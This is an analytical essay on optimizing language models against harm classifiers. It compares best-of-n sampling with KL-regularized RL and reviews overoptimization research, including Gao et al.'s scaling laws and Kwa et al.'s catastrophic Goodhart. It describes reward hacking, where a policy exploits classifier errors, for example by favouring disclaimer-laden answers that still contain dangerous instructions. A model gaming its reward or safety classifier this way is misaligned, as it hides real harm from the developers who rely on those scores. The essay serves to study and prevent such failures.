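Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it selects the same output from log-odds as from harm scores. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* notes more generally that any strictly increasing transformation preserves the ranking.

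For RL, the type of reward transformation matters. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, which only moves the policy along the same curve. Changing from harm scores to log-odds stretches some differences more than others, so it produces a different curve.

The three texts from the first section have harm scores of 0.0001 (A), 0.01 (B) and 0.70 (C). With minus the harm score as the reward and β = 0.2, the tilted policy raises B's probability relative to C's by a factor of about 31, but A's relative to B's by a factor of only 1.05. With minus the log-odds as the reward and β = 1.58, it raises B's probability relative to C's by about the same factor, but A's relative to B's by a factor of more than 18. Most of the KL under the log-odds reward may therefore come from shifting probability among texts that the classifier already scores as harmless.

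Best-of-n has the same problem with either form of the score. In the running example, suppose the flagged 13.5% of outputs all score above 0.99, the rest all score below 0.01, and no two scores are equal. Best-of-4 lowers the flagged share to 0.03%, as it did with verdicts, but its KL is now 0.64 nats instead of 0.14. The extra half nat comes from preferring a score of 0.001 to one of 0.009. Ideal RL trained on the harm score reaches the same flagged share for about 0.14 nats because it hardly reacts to such small differences.

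This example is consistent with the near-optimality result of Gui and colleagues, which concerns win rate, where a win by 0.008 counts as much as a win by 0.98. Gui and colleagues say that win rate is inappropriate when rewards have an absolute scale, as the harm score does if its user reads it as a probability. The additional KL is wasted if the classifier's ranking of low-scoring texts reflects only style or length, because preferring 0.001 to 0.009 then changes the text without making it safer. If the ranking reflects real differences in harm, the same preference lowers judged harm.

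A developer can also choose between these behaviours. Training RL on ranks instead of scores leads to almost the same policy as best-of-n, as Gui and colleagues' formula implies. Conversely, soft best-of-n takes the size of scores into account by weighting its n draws by exp(λ · reward). As n grows, it approaches the tilted policy with β = 1/λ without any training, as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* describes.

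### Where trained RL falls short

RL training only approximates the tilted policy, partly because the tilted policy adjusts the answers to each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same weights for all prompts. An update that makes one answer less harmful can also change the length, tone or content of others.

For verdicts, the total KL is the two-coin KL plus the average KL within the flagged and passing groups, and the second part measures these side effects. It is zero for best-of-n and the tilted policy. If a trained model lowers the flagged rate from 13.5% to 1.8% with a measured KL of 0.60 nats, the reduction requires only 0.09 nats, and the other 0.51 comes from changes among outputs with the same verdict. If training always divided its KL in this proportion, a budget of 0.2 nats would lower the flagged rate only to about 6%, while best-of-4 with verdicts reaches 0.03% within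 the same budget.

Gui and colleagues observed large side effects when they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, on dialogue and summarization with direct preference optimization (DPO) and a related method, IPO. Both methods learn from pairs of better and worse answers instead of running the RL loop, and DPO aims at the same kind of tilted policy as RL. At the same win rates as Gui and colleagues' own method, the DPO and IPO models' answers changed much more, in some cases nearly doubling in average length. The estimated KL did not reflect these length differences well.

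For IPO, Gui and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective, which rewards raising the ratio of the better answer's probability to the worse one's. The model can do this by making both answers less likely, as long as the worse one's probability falls by a larger factor. In their experiments, the lost probability tended to go to very long answers. PPO has a different objective, so this fault need not occur in RL on a harm score.

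The paper's own method, BoNBoN, trains the model to imitate best-of-n, using the best and worst of up to eight samples. It reached high win rates with much smaller changes in length, which suggests that much of the length change under other methods came from how they trained the model, not from the goal of raising the score. But the same reward model ranked the training samples and determined the win rates, so we can't tell from this experiment whether any of the models overoptimized.

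RL also has to estimate its KL penalty from a limited number of samples. Gui and colleagues warn that training may exploit errors in this estimate, so that the policy drifts further than the estimate indicates. Best-of-n can control its drift without such an estimate.

These shortcomings help explain why best-of-n often looks better in experiments than the theory of ideal RL suggests. Beirami and colleagues cite three papers in which best-of-n achieves a better trade-off between win rate and KL than KL-regularized RL. In one of them, Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n. On a plot of average harm score against true KL, ideal RL cannot do worse than best-of-n, so if a trained model does, the cause is its training or the reward it was trained on.

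## First view: a harm classifier is one more proxy, so the same curves apply

Researchers have measured overoptimization mainly for reward models, language models that score how good an answer is and are usually trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. On the first view, a harm classifier's score is learned and imperfect, like a reward model's, so judged harm should first fall and then rise as optimization continues.

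Wachi and colleagues come close to stating this view when they describe guard models such as Llama Guard as imperfect proxies. In their setting, however, selection maximizes a separate reward among the outputs that pass the filter. This view goes further by applying the reward-model curves to selection on the harm score itself.

### The experiment behind the curves

Tracing a gold curve takes far more judgements than people can supply at a reasonable cost. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It scored pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was marked as preferred, which produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons. The researchers kept 10% for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million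 and 3 billion parameters. They could then use the gold model to score any answer that a proxy scored highly.

The reference policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human-written answers to instructions, and most experiments used one with 1.2 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues optimized against each proxy with both best-of-n and PPO, and left out the KL penalty in all but one set of PPO runs. They calculated the KL for best-of-n as ln n − (n − 1)/n. They shifted the scores so that the reference policy averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one, so a gold score of 0.5 is half a standard deviation above the reference policy's average.

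One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a higher proxy score (0.90) but a lower gold score (−0.34). At n = 30,000 the best answer was a pothole, and the gold score rose back to 0.55. Gold scores on single prompts are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

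### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plot gold scores against d, the square root of KL. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change: lowering a flagged share from 50% to 40% takes about four times as much KL as lowering it to 45%. Taking the square root makes d behave more like an ordinary distance. They found that these two formulas fit the average gold score R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

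RL: R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

Both coefficients are positive, and each combination of method and proxy has its own pair. Roughly, α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors then lower it. This β is unrelated to the β that weights the KL penalty in RL.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

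d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β).

The gold score is back to zero at d = α/β. That is twice the distance, or four times the KL.

For RL, the derivative of d · ln d is ln d + 1, so the slope is α − β · ln d − β. The peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold score of β·d.

The gold score returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e times the distance and about 7.4 times the KL.

As an example, take invented coefficients of α = 0.6 and β = 0.15 for best-of-n, and α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 for RL:

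| KL (nats) | n for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 150 | 0.60 (peak) | 0.46 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| 55 | out of reach | – | 0.74 (peak) |

With these numbers, best-of-n is better at budgets below about 7 nats and RL is better above that. If harm followed the same curves, which method removes more harm would depend on the KL budget.

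The RL peak is also very sensitive to β. If β were 10% smaller, the best-of-n peak would move from 4 nats to 4.9, but the RL peak would move from 55 nats to 106. A small error in the fitted RL curve could therefore make a developer's KL budget far too high or too low.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then predicted their new results well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The RL formula's slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero, and they don't expect the formula to hold there. They tried a version without this flaw, but it extrapolated worse.

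### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave better gold scores and a smaller β. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For RL, α hardly depended on size, so a larger proxy helped almost entirely by reducing β. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

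The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, so it gained less from optimization, but the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL.

PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. The KL of best-of-n grows only with ln n. Each PPO update starts from the policy the last one produced, and without a KL penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. For this reason, Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimized. The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. On that plot, PPO at first needs a larger gain in proxy score for the same gain in gold score, but it reaches a higher gold peak.

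The KL penalty did little more than stop the training early. At a given KL, PPO with a penalty reached a higher proxy score than PPO without one, which brought it closer to the tilted policy's ideal trade-off between proxy score and KL, but its gold score was the same. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also calculate what retraining the proxy during RL would achieve. Suppose that a developer divides the distance d into k equal stages and trains a new proxy on fresh data before each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold score is

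k · (d/k) · (α − β · ln(d/k)) = d · (α − β · ln d + β · ln k)

so retraining adds β · d · ln k. In the example above, four stages would raise the gold score at 55 nats from 0.74 to 1.76. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

### Why the gold score falls instead of levelling off

Ordinary noise in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose that the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues prove that the expected gold gain is then the proxy gain multiplied by

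Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the noise has a third of the gold score's variance, three quarters of every gain in the proxy score is also a gain in the gold score. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. This is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The researchers attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. Optimization moves the policy towards text unlike anything in the proxy's training data, where a high proxy score no longer goes with a high gold score. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length itself. Strong optimization then produces answers far longer than any in the training data, and the extra length no longer improves them. On this reading, β mostly measures how badly the proxy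 fails on unfamiliar text, which would explain why β shrinks as proxies get larger.

That reading fits the curves, but Gao and colleagues did not test it separately. They acknowledge that noise with a different distribution could also make the gold score fall.

### The curves in later experiments

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduced the pattern with open models from the Pythia family and a different gold model. Its PPO runs showed the same kind of decline. For best-of-n, the experimenters added 25% noise to the training labels because overoptimization was otherwise hard to see at the values of n they could run. With a decent proxy, the best-of-n peak may therefore lie at a larger n than most developers use.

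In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same curves in methods that have no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a similar method called SLiC. For each method they tried seven strengths of the KL penalty. The gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to one written by a person.

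With all three methods, win rates rose with KL and then fell. Models with a loose constraint on KL often did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse. The smallest models overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization.

These results extend the first view to a bounded measure, because the win rate also fell, even though it can only range from 0 to 1. Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, did about as well. The data are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than they are for either formula.

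The same shape may also have a different cause here. DPO and similar methods learn from a fixed set of comparisons, and Rafailov and colleagues show that many different policies can fit such a set equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons of the first and second answers, with opposite results. A policy that splits its probability between these two answers minimizes DPO's training loss, but so does a policy that always gives the third answer, which nobody judged. In this case the policy drifts because the data don't rule the drift out, not because a proxy rewards it.

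An experiment on mathematics used a gold measure even closer to a harm verdict. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, ran best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where an answer is either right or wrong. They used three small language models and two reward models. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy best-of-256, which has a KL of at most 4.5 nats, gained or lost compared with a single answer:

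| Reference model | OASST reward model (1.4 billion parameters) | Skywork reward model (1.7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | −1.5 | +2.1 |

With the OASST model, the average proxy score kept rising with n while accuracy eventually fell. For Qwen, the strongest of the three, a single answer was better than any larger n the researchers tried. With the Skywork model, which ranks answers to these problems far better, best-of-256 improved accuracy for all three. A yes-or-no gold measure can therefore show overoptimization, but at the same KL one proxy may lower accuracy while another of similar size raises it.

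### How far the training data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the coefficients depend on the amount of training data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one for the achievable gold gain. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K).

Their theory treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a fraction p of the answers relevant. The average gold gain of any policy is then at most

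σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

This bound combines two limits, one from the KL budget and one from the data. A policy whose KL from the reference policy is K can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K), however much its designer knows. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and about 2pM of these are relevant to a given prompt. The designer knows nothing about the rest, so using the data can at most match choosing the best of about 2pM random draws, which raises the average reward by at most σ√(2 · ln(1 + 2pM)).

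Suppose that M is 300,000 and one answer in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt. The data limit then equals the KL limit at a KL budget of ln 601, or 6.4 nats, and a larger budget can't raise the ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more nats. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the data.

The researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as gold and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For every proxy, they recorded the highest gold gain at any n. Among the proxies with 0.6 billion parameters, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself.

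The evidence for logarithmic growth is strong, but the evidence for the square root is more mixed than these figures suggest. Plain log M explained 99.0% for the same proxy, and the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

The fits were almost the same for best-of-n and for the tilted policy, which Aouad and colleagues approximated by reweighting the 8,192 answers. This agrees with the theory of ideal RL, but they didn't update a policy, so the result doesn't cover the side effects of actual training.

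Their theorem also predicts a milder result than Gao and colleagues' curves show. Beyond the data limit, the gain levels off but doesn't fall. This is because the theorem assumes an ideal proxy, equal to the expected gold reward given the data. For any policy, the average proxy score then equals the expected gold score, so raising one raises the other. A decline requires a proxy that is systematically wrong about text outside its training data.

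### The argument for harm classifiers

A harm classifier also learns from finite data. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard on about 10,500 examples, compared with the 90,000 comparisons behind Gao and colleagues' larger proxies. Labeling one text differs from comparing two, so the numbers aren't exactly equivalent. But if a logarithmic law like Aouad and colleagues' also holds for labels, the smaller dataset would support a KL budget about 2 nats lower.

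Optimization pushes a harm classifier onto unfamiliar text, just as it does a reward model. Suppose disclaimers in the classifier's training data usually came with harmless answers. The classifier may then give its best scores to answers full of disclaimers, including some that contain dangerous instructions. The reference policy rarely writes such answers, so they hardly affect the classifier's measured accuracy, but best-of-n with a large n would find them.

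The running example shows how much this could matter. Take two classifiers that both have its error rates at the threshold, so each misses harmful outputs that make up 1.0% of everything the policy writes. For one classifier, these missed outputs are scattered evenly among the passing ones. For the other, half of them are concentrated in the best-scoring 1% of all outputs, so that half of this top 1% is harmful. If no two scores tie, best-of-n gives the following results:

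| n | KL (nats) | Harmful share, misses scattered | Harmful share, misses concentrated at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.2% | 7.9% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.2% | 24.0% |

Harm levels off when the misses are scattered, but when they are concentrated at the top, it starts to rise after n = 3 and by n = 64 is more than twice its level without optimization. Both classifiers produce scores between 0 and 1, and they would do equally well on a standard accuracy test at the threshold. Limits on the harm score therefore don't protect best-of-n, which uses only the ranking.

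Ideal RL would be at risk mainly when trained on log-odds, because training on the harm score rewards this top 1% little more than other low-scoring outputs.

If the first view is right, remedies that work for reward models should also work for harm classifiers. Larger classifiers and more training data should delay the rise in judged harm. So should periodic retraining on the policy's latest outputs, since the classifier would then have trained on text like the text it scores.

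### What these experiments did not test

None of these studies used a harm label as the gold measure. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues took their gold scores from reward models, and those scores have no fixed range. Win rates and accuracy do have a fixed range, and both still fell under optimization, so a fixed range is not itself a reason to expect harm to behave differently. But none of the experiments optimized a harm probability between 0 and 1.

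The formulas can't apply unchanged to harm, because both predict a gold score that eventually falls without limit, while the share of harmful outputs can't exceed 100%. Improvement is limited too, since on a prompt where 10% of outputs are harmful, the largest possible gain is 10 percentage points. In the table above, harm under the concentrated classifier would level off at 50% as n grows. A formula might still describe harm over the first few nats, as it did for win rates, but a developer couldn't rely on it for larger budgets.

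Prompts also differ in how much harm there is to remove. Optimizing against a reward model has room to improve the answer to nearly any prompt. But on an innocuous prompt, the reference policy may write almost nothing harmful, so optimization can only leave harm unchanged or increase it. An average harm curve therefore depends heavily on the share of provocative prompts in the test set, which there was no need to vary in the reward-model studies.

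Gao and colleagues name two further limits of their setup. Reward models may be too similar to one another for one to substitute for human judgement, and the gold model may differ from what people want. Both limits also apply when a second classifier measures judged harm.

Even among reward models, the decline is not universal. The largest IPO model hardly showed it, and best-of-256 with the Skywork model still improved accuracy. The results support the claim that judged harm can rise under optimization, but they don't show the KL at which it would start to rise for any particular classifier. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports that RL reduced the amount of harm one safety judge missed, even though a growing share of the remaining harm was of the kind that judge misses.

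## Second view: a bounded harm score levels off

The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted to reward models eventually fall without limit, but a share of harmful outputs can't fall below zero. On the second view, optimizing a harm score lowers judged harm to a floor, where it stays however hard the developer optimizes.

This view extends arguments from research on program tests and from RL theory to harm classifiers. It is correct for verdicts, but it holds for scores only under a further condition, which ordinary accuracy tests hardly check.

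### The floor under a verdict

On a given prompt, let p be the share of the reference policy's outputs that are harmful, m the classifier's miss rate and f its false alarm rate. Harmful outputs that pass make up pm of all outputs, and harmless ones that pass make up (1 − p)(1 − f). Threshold rejection sampling returns a random passing output, so the harmful share of its answers is

floor = pm / [pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

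In the running example, p and m are 10% and f is 5%, which gives 0.010/0.865, or 1.16%.

Best-of-n with verdicts approaches the same floor from above. It lowers the flagged share from F to Fⁿ, so

judged harm = floor + Fⁿ · (harmful share of flagged outputs − floor)

In the example, judged harm has already fallen to 1.18% at n = 4. It can't rise again as long as flagged outputs are harmful more often than passing ones, which is true of any classifier that does better than chance (m + f < 1). Ideal RL trained on verdicts has the same floor because, on a single prompt, it produces the same policies as best-of-n.

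The floor is easier to understand in terms of odds. Filtering multiplies the odds that an output is harmful by m/(1 − f), whatever the prompt. This factor is 0.105 in the running example and 0.348 at the error rates that NVIDIA lists for Llama Guard 4. If the error rates are the same for every prompt, the floors are:

| Harmful share before filtering | Floor, running example | Floor, Llama Guard 4 rates |
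|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 25.8% |
| 90% | 48.6% | 75.8% |

Harm can therefore stabilize at a high level. On the most provocative prompts, about half of the answers remain harmful even with the better classifier and unlimited draws.

### The same limit in tests of computer programs

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a matching limit for computer code. They studied language models that write solutions to a programming task until one passes a set of unit tests, which check its output on a few inputs. Such tests accept some incorrect programs, just as a harm classifier passes some harmful texts. Stroebl and colleagues call these programs false positives, which correspond to the harm classifier's misses. On any one task, drawing more programs doesn't change the share of incorrect ones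 among those that pass, so more computing can't raise accuracy above a ceiling.

To measure this ceiling, they ran the passing programs through the larger test sets of the HumanEval+ and MBPP+ benchmarks. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. Several of these models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The floor formula predicts this pattern even if the tests miss the same share of incorrect programs from every model, because weaker models write more incorrect programs.

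Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of accepted programs that were incorrect grew as they allowed more attempts per task, which the formula for a single prompt doesn't predict. Most tasks were either easy or hard. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts mainly added answers to hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

Their theoretical model estimates the size of the effect from values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. 58% of tasks are easy, and Llama solves those 87% of the time and the others 13% of the time. The tests reject three quarters of incorrect programs. With these values, 16% of accepted programs are wrong if Llama has one attempt per task, and 28% if it has unlimited attempts.

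The same could happen with harm if a system refuses to answer whenever no output passes. Suppose that 1% of outputs are harmful for half of the prompts and 90% are for the other half, with the classifier from the running example. If the system draws once per prompt, 8% of its answers are harmful, compared with 24% if it can draw without limit. The figure rises because the system answers many more of the provocative prompts, even though the harmful share of answers to each prompt stays the same. A researcher who plots harm per answer against the number of draws could mistake this for overoptimization. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem because it answers every prompt at every n.

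Stroebl and colleagues then counted a correct program as a benefit of 1 and an incorrect one as a loss. When the loss was 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they plotted, even with free computing. When the loss was large enough, the best number was zero. The same reasoning supports refusing some prompts that could produce harmful answers. On the 90% prompt, a passing output is harmful 49% of the time. If a harmful answer does four times as much damage as a harmless one does good, refusing is better than giving an answer chosen from any number of draws.

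### When the classifier returns scores

With scores, best-of-n keeps selecting among outputs that pass, so the floor formula no longer applies. What matters is how common harm is at each rank. Let h(u) be the probability that an output at rank u is harmful, where u = 1 is the best score. Weighting each rank by n·uⁿ⁻¹, as best-of-n does, gives

judged harm = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · h(u) du

As n grows, nearly all the weight moves to ranks close to 1, and judged harm approaches h(1), the harmful share among the very best-scoring outputs. The second view is therefore right that judged harm eventually levels off, but it may rise a lot first.

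Integration by parts gives the condition under which it can't rise:

judged harm = h(1) − ∫₀¹ uⁿ · h′(u) du

If harm never becomes more common as the rank improves, h′ is never positive, and judged harm falls steadily towards h(1). Judged harm can rise only if some better-ranked outputs are harmful more often than worse-ranked ones.

Take a classifier that ranks most outputs well but fails at the very top. The harmful share is 30% below rank 0.3, 1% from there to rank 0.99, and 20% in the top 1%. The integral then becomes

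judged harm = 0.20 + 0.29 · 0.3ⁿ − 0.19 · 0.99ⁿ

| n | KL (nats) | Judged harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9.9% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 4.0% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 2.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 3.8% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 10.0% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 18.6% |

The 0.3ⁿ term comes from the harmful outputs at the bottom of the ranking, and four draws almost eliminate it. The 0.99ⁿ term changes slowly, so the failure at the top of the ranking hardly matters at n = 4 but dominates by n = 64, when harm is back above its starting level. Because the harm score is bounded, judged harm eventually levels off just below 20%, but it still rises for every n above 4 that a developer is likely to use.

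Judged harm is also capped at each n, because best-of-n can return a harmful output only if at least one of the n draws is harmful. If the reference policy writes harmful text with probability p, judged harm can't exceed 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, even with a classifier that ranks every harmful output first. When p is 10%, the cap is 34% for best-of-4 and 99.9% for best-of-64. On an innocuous prompt where p is 0.1%, the cap for best-of-64 is 6.2%.

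Knowing the KL of best-of-n doesn't help predict h. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) points out that earlier analyses of best-of-n's reward and KL, including those by Beirami, Mroueh, Yang and their colleagues, give no guarantee about true performance when the reward model is wrong.

Experiments unrelated to harm show that the gold measure can decline even when both it and the proxy reward are bounded. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) scaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and used accuracy on mathematics and chemistry questions as the gold measure. They ran best-of-n with three language models and four reward models, for n up to 1,024. Typically, accuracy rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

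Both the proxy reward and accuracy did level off at fairly small n under a different selection rule. This rule picks among the n draws with probabilities proportional to their rewards, so a draw with a reward of 0.999 has almost the same chance as one with 0.991. On some combinations of models, the rule also missed gains that best-of-n achieved. For a harm score s, the equivalent rule would accept each output with probability 1 − s. It would rarely return outputs with high harm scores and would hardly distinguish between those with low ones.

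### Calibration where it counts

The second view would also be true for scores if the harm score were perfectly calibrated on the reference policy's outputs for a prompt, so that, for example, exactly 1% of the outputs with a score of 0.01 were harmful. Then h(u) would be the score at rank u, which falls as the rank improves, so judged harm could only fall as n increased. The same is true of ideal RL, because it also reweights outputs by score alone and leaves the harmful share at each score unchanged.

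Standard calibration tests can't establish this. If the classifier in the example above gave its top 1% of outputs a score of 0.0001 when 20% of them were harmful, that error would add only 0.2 percentage points to the expected calibration error, which averages over all outputs. Published values for Llama Guard 3 are 9.5 and 24 points, so an error of this size would go unnoticed.

Labeling a random sample isn't much better, because only about ten of every 1,000 outputs from the reference policy belong to the top 1%, and about two of those would be harmful. A developer learns more by labeling the outputs of best-of-64, because 47% of them come from the top 1%. Among 200 best-of-64 outputs, raters would find about 20 harmful ones, compared with four if harm had stayed at its minimum of 2%.

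Trained RL needs an even stronger condition because it changes the text as well as the scores, and may learn to write harmful outputs that the reference policy almost never produces. Calibration on the reference policy's outputs doesn't show whether the scores are calibrated on these new ones. The miss rate can change for the same reason, so even the floor for verdicts isn't guaranteed after training.

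### What a bounded reward rules out in RL

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the sum of true utility and an error. They show that whether a KL penalty protects RL from errors in its reward depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

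If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any proxy reward with almost no KL divergence. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. A policy that produces errors above 1,000 once in every 1,000 answers raises the average proxy reward by about 1 or more, with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. Producing errors above a million once in every million answers raises it by at least as much, with only 0.00003 nats. Nearly all the policy's answers stay the same, so true utility hardly improves. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

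A policy can't gain a large average reward from rare extreme outputs if the reward has a fixed range, as Kwa and colleagues note. If the reward is minus the harm score, an output that appears once in 1,000 answers can change the average by at most 0.001. To lower the average harm score by 0.10, the policy must change a substantial share of its answers, which requires a KL divergence of at least 0.02 nats by the bound from the section on ideal RL. The limit has to apply to each output separately. Kwa and colleagues show that capping the average reward doesn't help, because a policy can then reach the cap through a few extreme outputs, while the KL penalty favors leaving everything else unchanged.

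However, ordinary reward models don't seem to have this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of random and model-written texts. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. Using the best sequence in 1% of answers would have required more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

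Gao and colleagues nevertheless found overoptimization with reward models. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this happened because the errors depended on true utility. They guarantee that with light-tailed errors, true utility grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks, but this requires the errors to be independent of utility. Errors that only average zero at every level of utility are not enough. In one of their counterexamples, utility follows a normal distribution and the proxy is exactly right for very good and very bad outputs, but has large random errors for mediocre ones. Selecting for extreme proxy scores then picks mediocre outputs whose errors raised their scores, and average utility returns to its starting value.

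Harm scores can't satisfy the independence condition, because the direction of their error depends on the truth. A score between 0 and 1 can only be too low for a harmful output, whose true value is 1, and only too high for a harmless one, whose true value is 0. The theorem that guarantees good outcomes also assumes that utility has no upper limit, whereas harm can't fall below zero. A fixed range therefore rules out the catastrophic case but doesn't make the theorem apply.

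Kwa and colleagues add that limiting a reward can itself distort the aim. A trading program whose rewards are clipped has no incentive to avoid enormous losses. Similarly, a crude insult and instructions for a weapon may both get a harm score of 0.99, and RL then gives them the same reward. A policy could lower its average score by writing many fewer insults but slightly more weapon instructions.

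### Why log-odds and harm scores behave differently

As the section on ideal RL showed, training on log-odds keeps rewarding lower scores among texts that already look harmless, while training on the harm score hardly does.

The classifier from the best-of-n example shows what follows. Suppose that it gives the bottom 30% of outputs a harm score of 0.9, the next 69% a score of 0.01 and the top 1% a score of 0.0001. The harmful shares are still 30%, 1% and 20%. Ideal RL then gives these results:

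| Reward | β | KL (nats) | Judged harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus harm score | 0.3 | 0.27 | 1.9% |
| Minus harm score | 0.1 | 0.36 | 1.3% |
| Minus harm score | 0.01 | 0.37 | 1.7% |
| Minus harm score | 0.001 | 4.57 | 19.9% |
| Minus log-odds | 3 | 0.27 | 3.3% |
| Minus log-odds | 1 | 2.21 | 12.3% |
| Minus log-odds | 0.3 | 4.60 | 20.0% |

At 0.27 nats, training on log-odds leaves almost twice as much harm as training on the harm score. Log-odds training uses part of its KL to favour the top 1%, while training on the harm score uses nearly all of its KL to avoid the bottom 30%.

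A developer also has to choose β more carefully with log-odds than with the harm score. With the harm score, judged harm stays below 2% as β shrinks from 0.3 to 0.01, while with log-odds, reducing β from 3 to 1 nearly quadruples it. But as β keeps shrinking, judged harm eventually reaches about 20% with both rewards, because a small enough β makes even the difference between harm scores of 0.01 and 0.0001 decisive.

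### Bounded rewards in actual training

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested whether limiting the reward helps in practice. They trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with PPO and compared several ways of transforming an ordinary reward model's output. Their method subtracts the reward of a reference answer and applies a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that also turns log-odds into a probability. The result lies between 0 and 1, rising steeply while the new answer is about as good as the reference and flattening as the new answer gets better.

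After one pass through the training prompts, another language model compared the answers with those of the starting model. The win rates below are adjusted for length, and 50% means no change:

| Reward used in PPO | Limits on the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untransformed | none | 0.1% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | both sides, but moving | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | upper limit only | 47.6% |
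| Rescaled between the lowest and highest reward so far | both sides, but moving | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid centred on reference answers | both sides, fixed | 70.8% |

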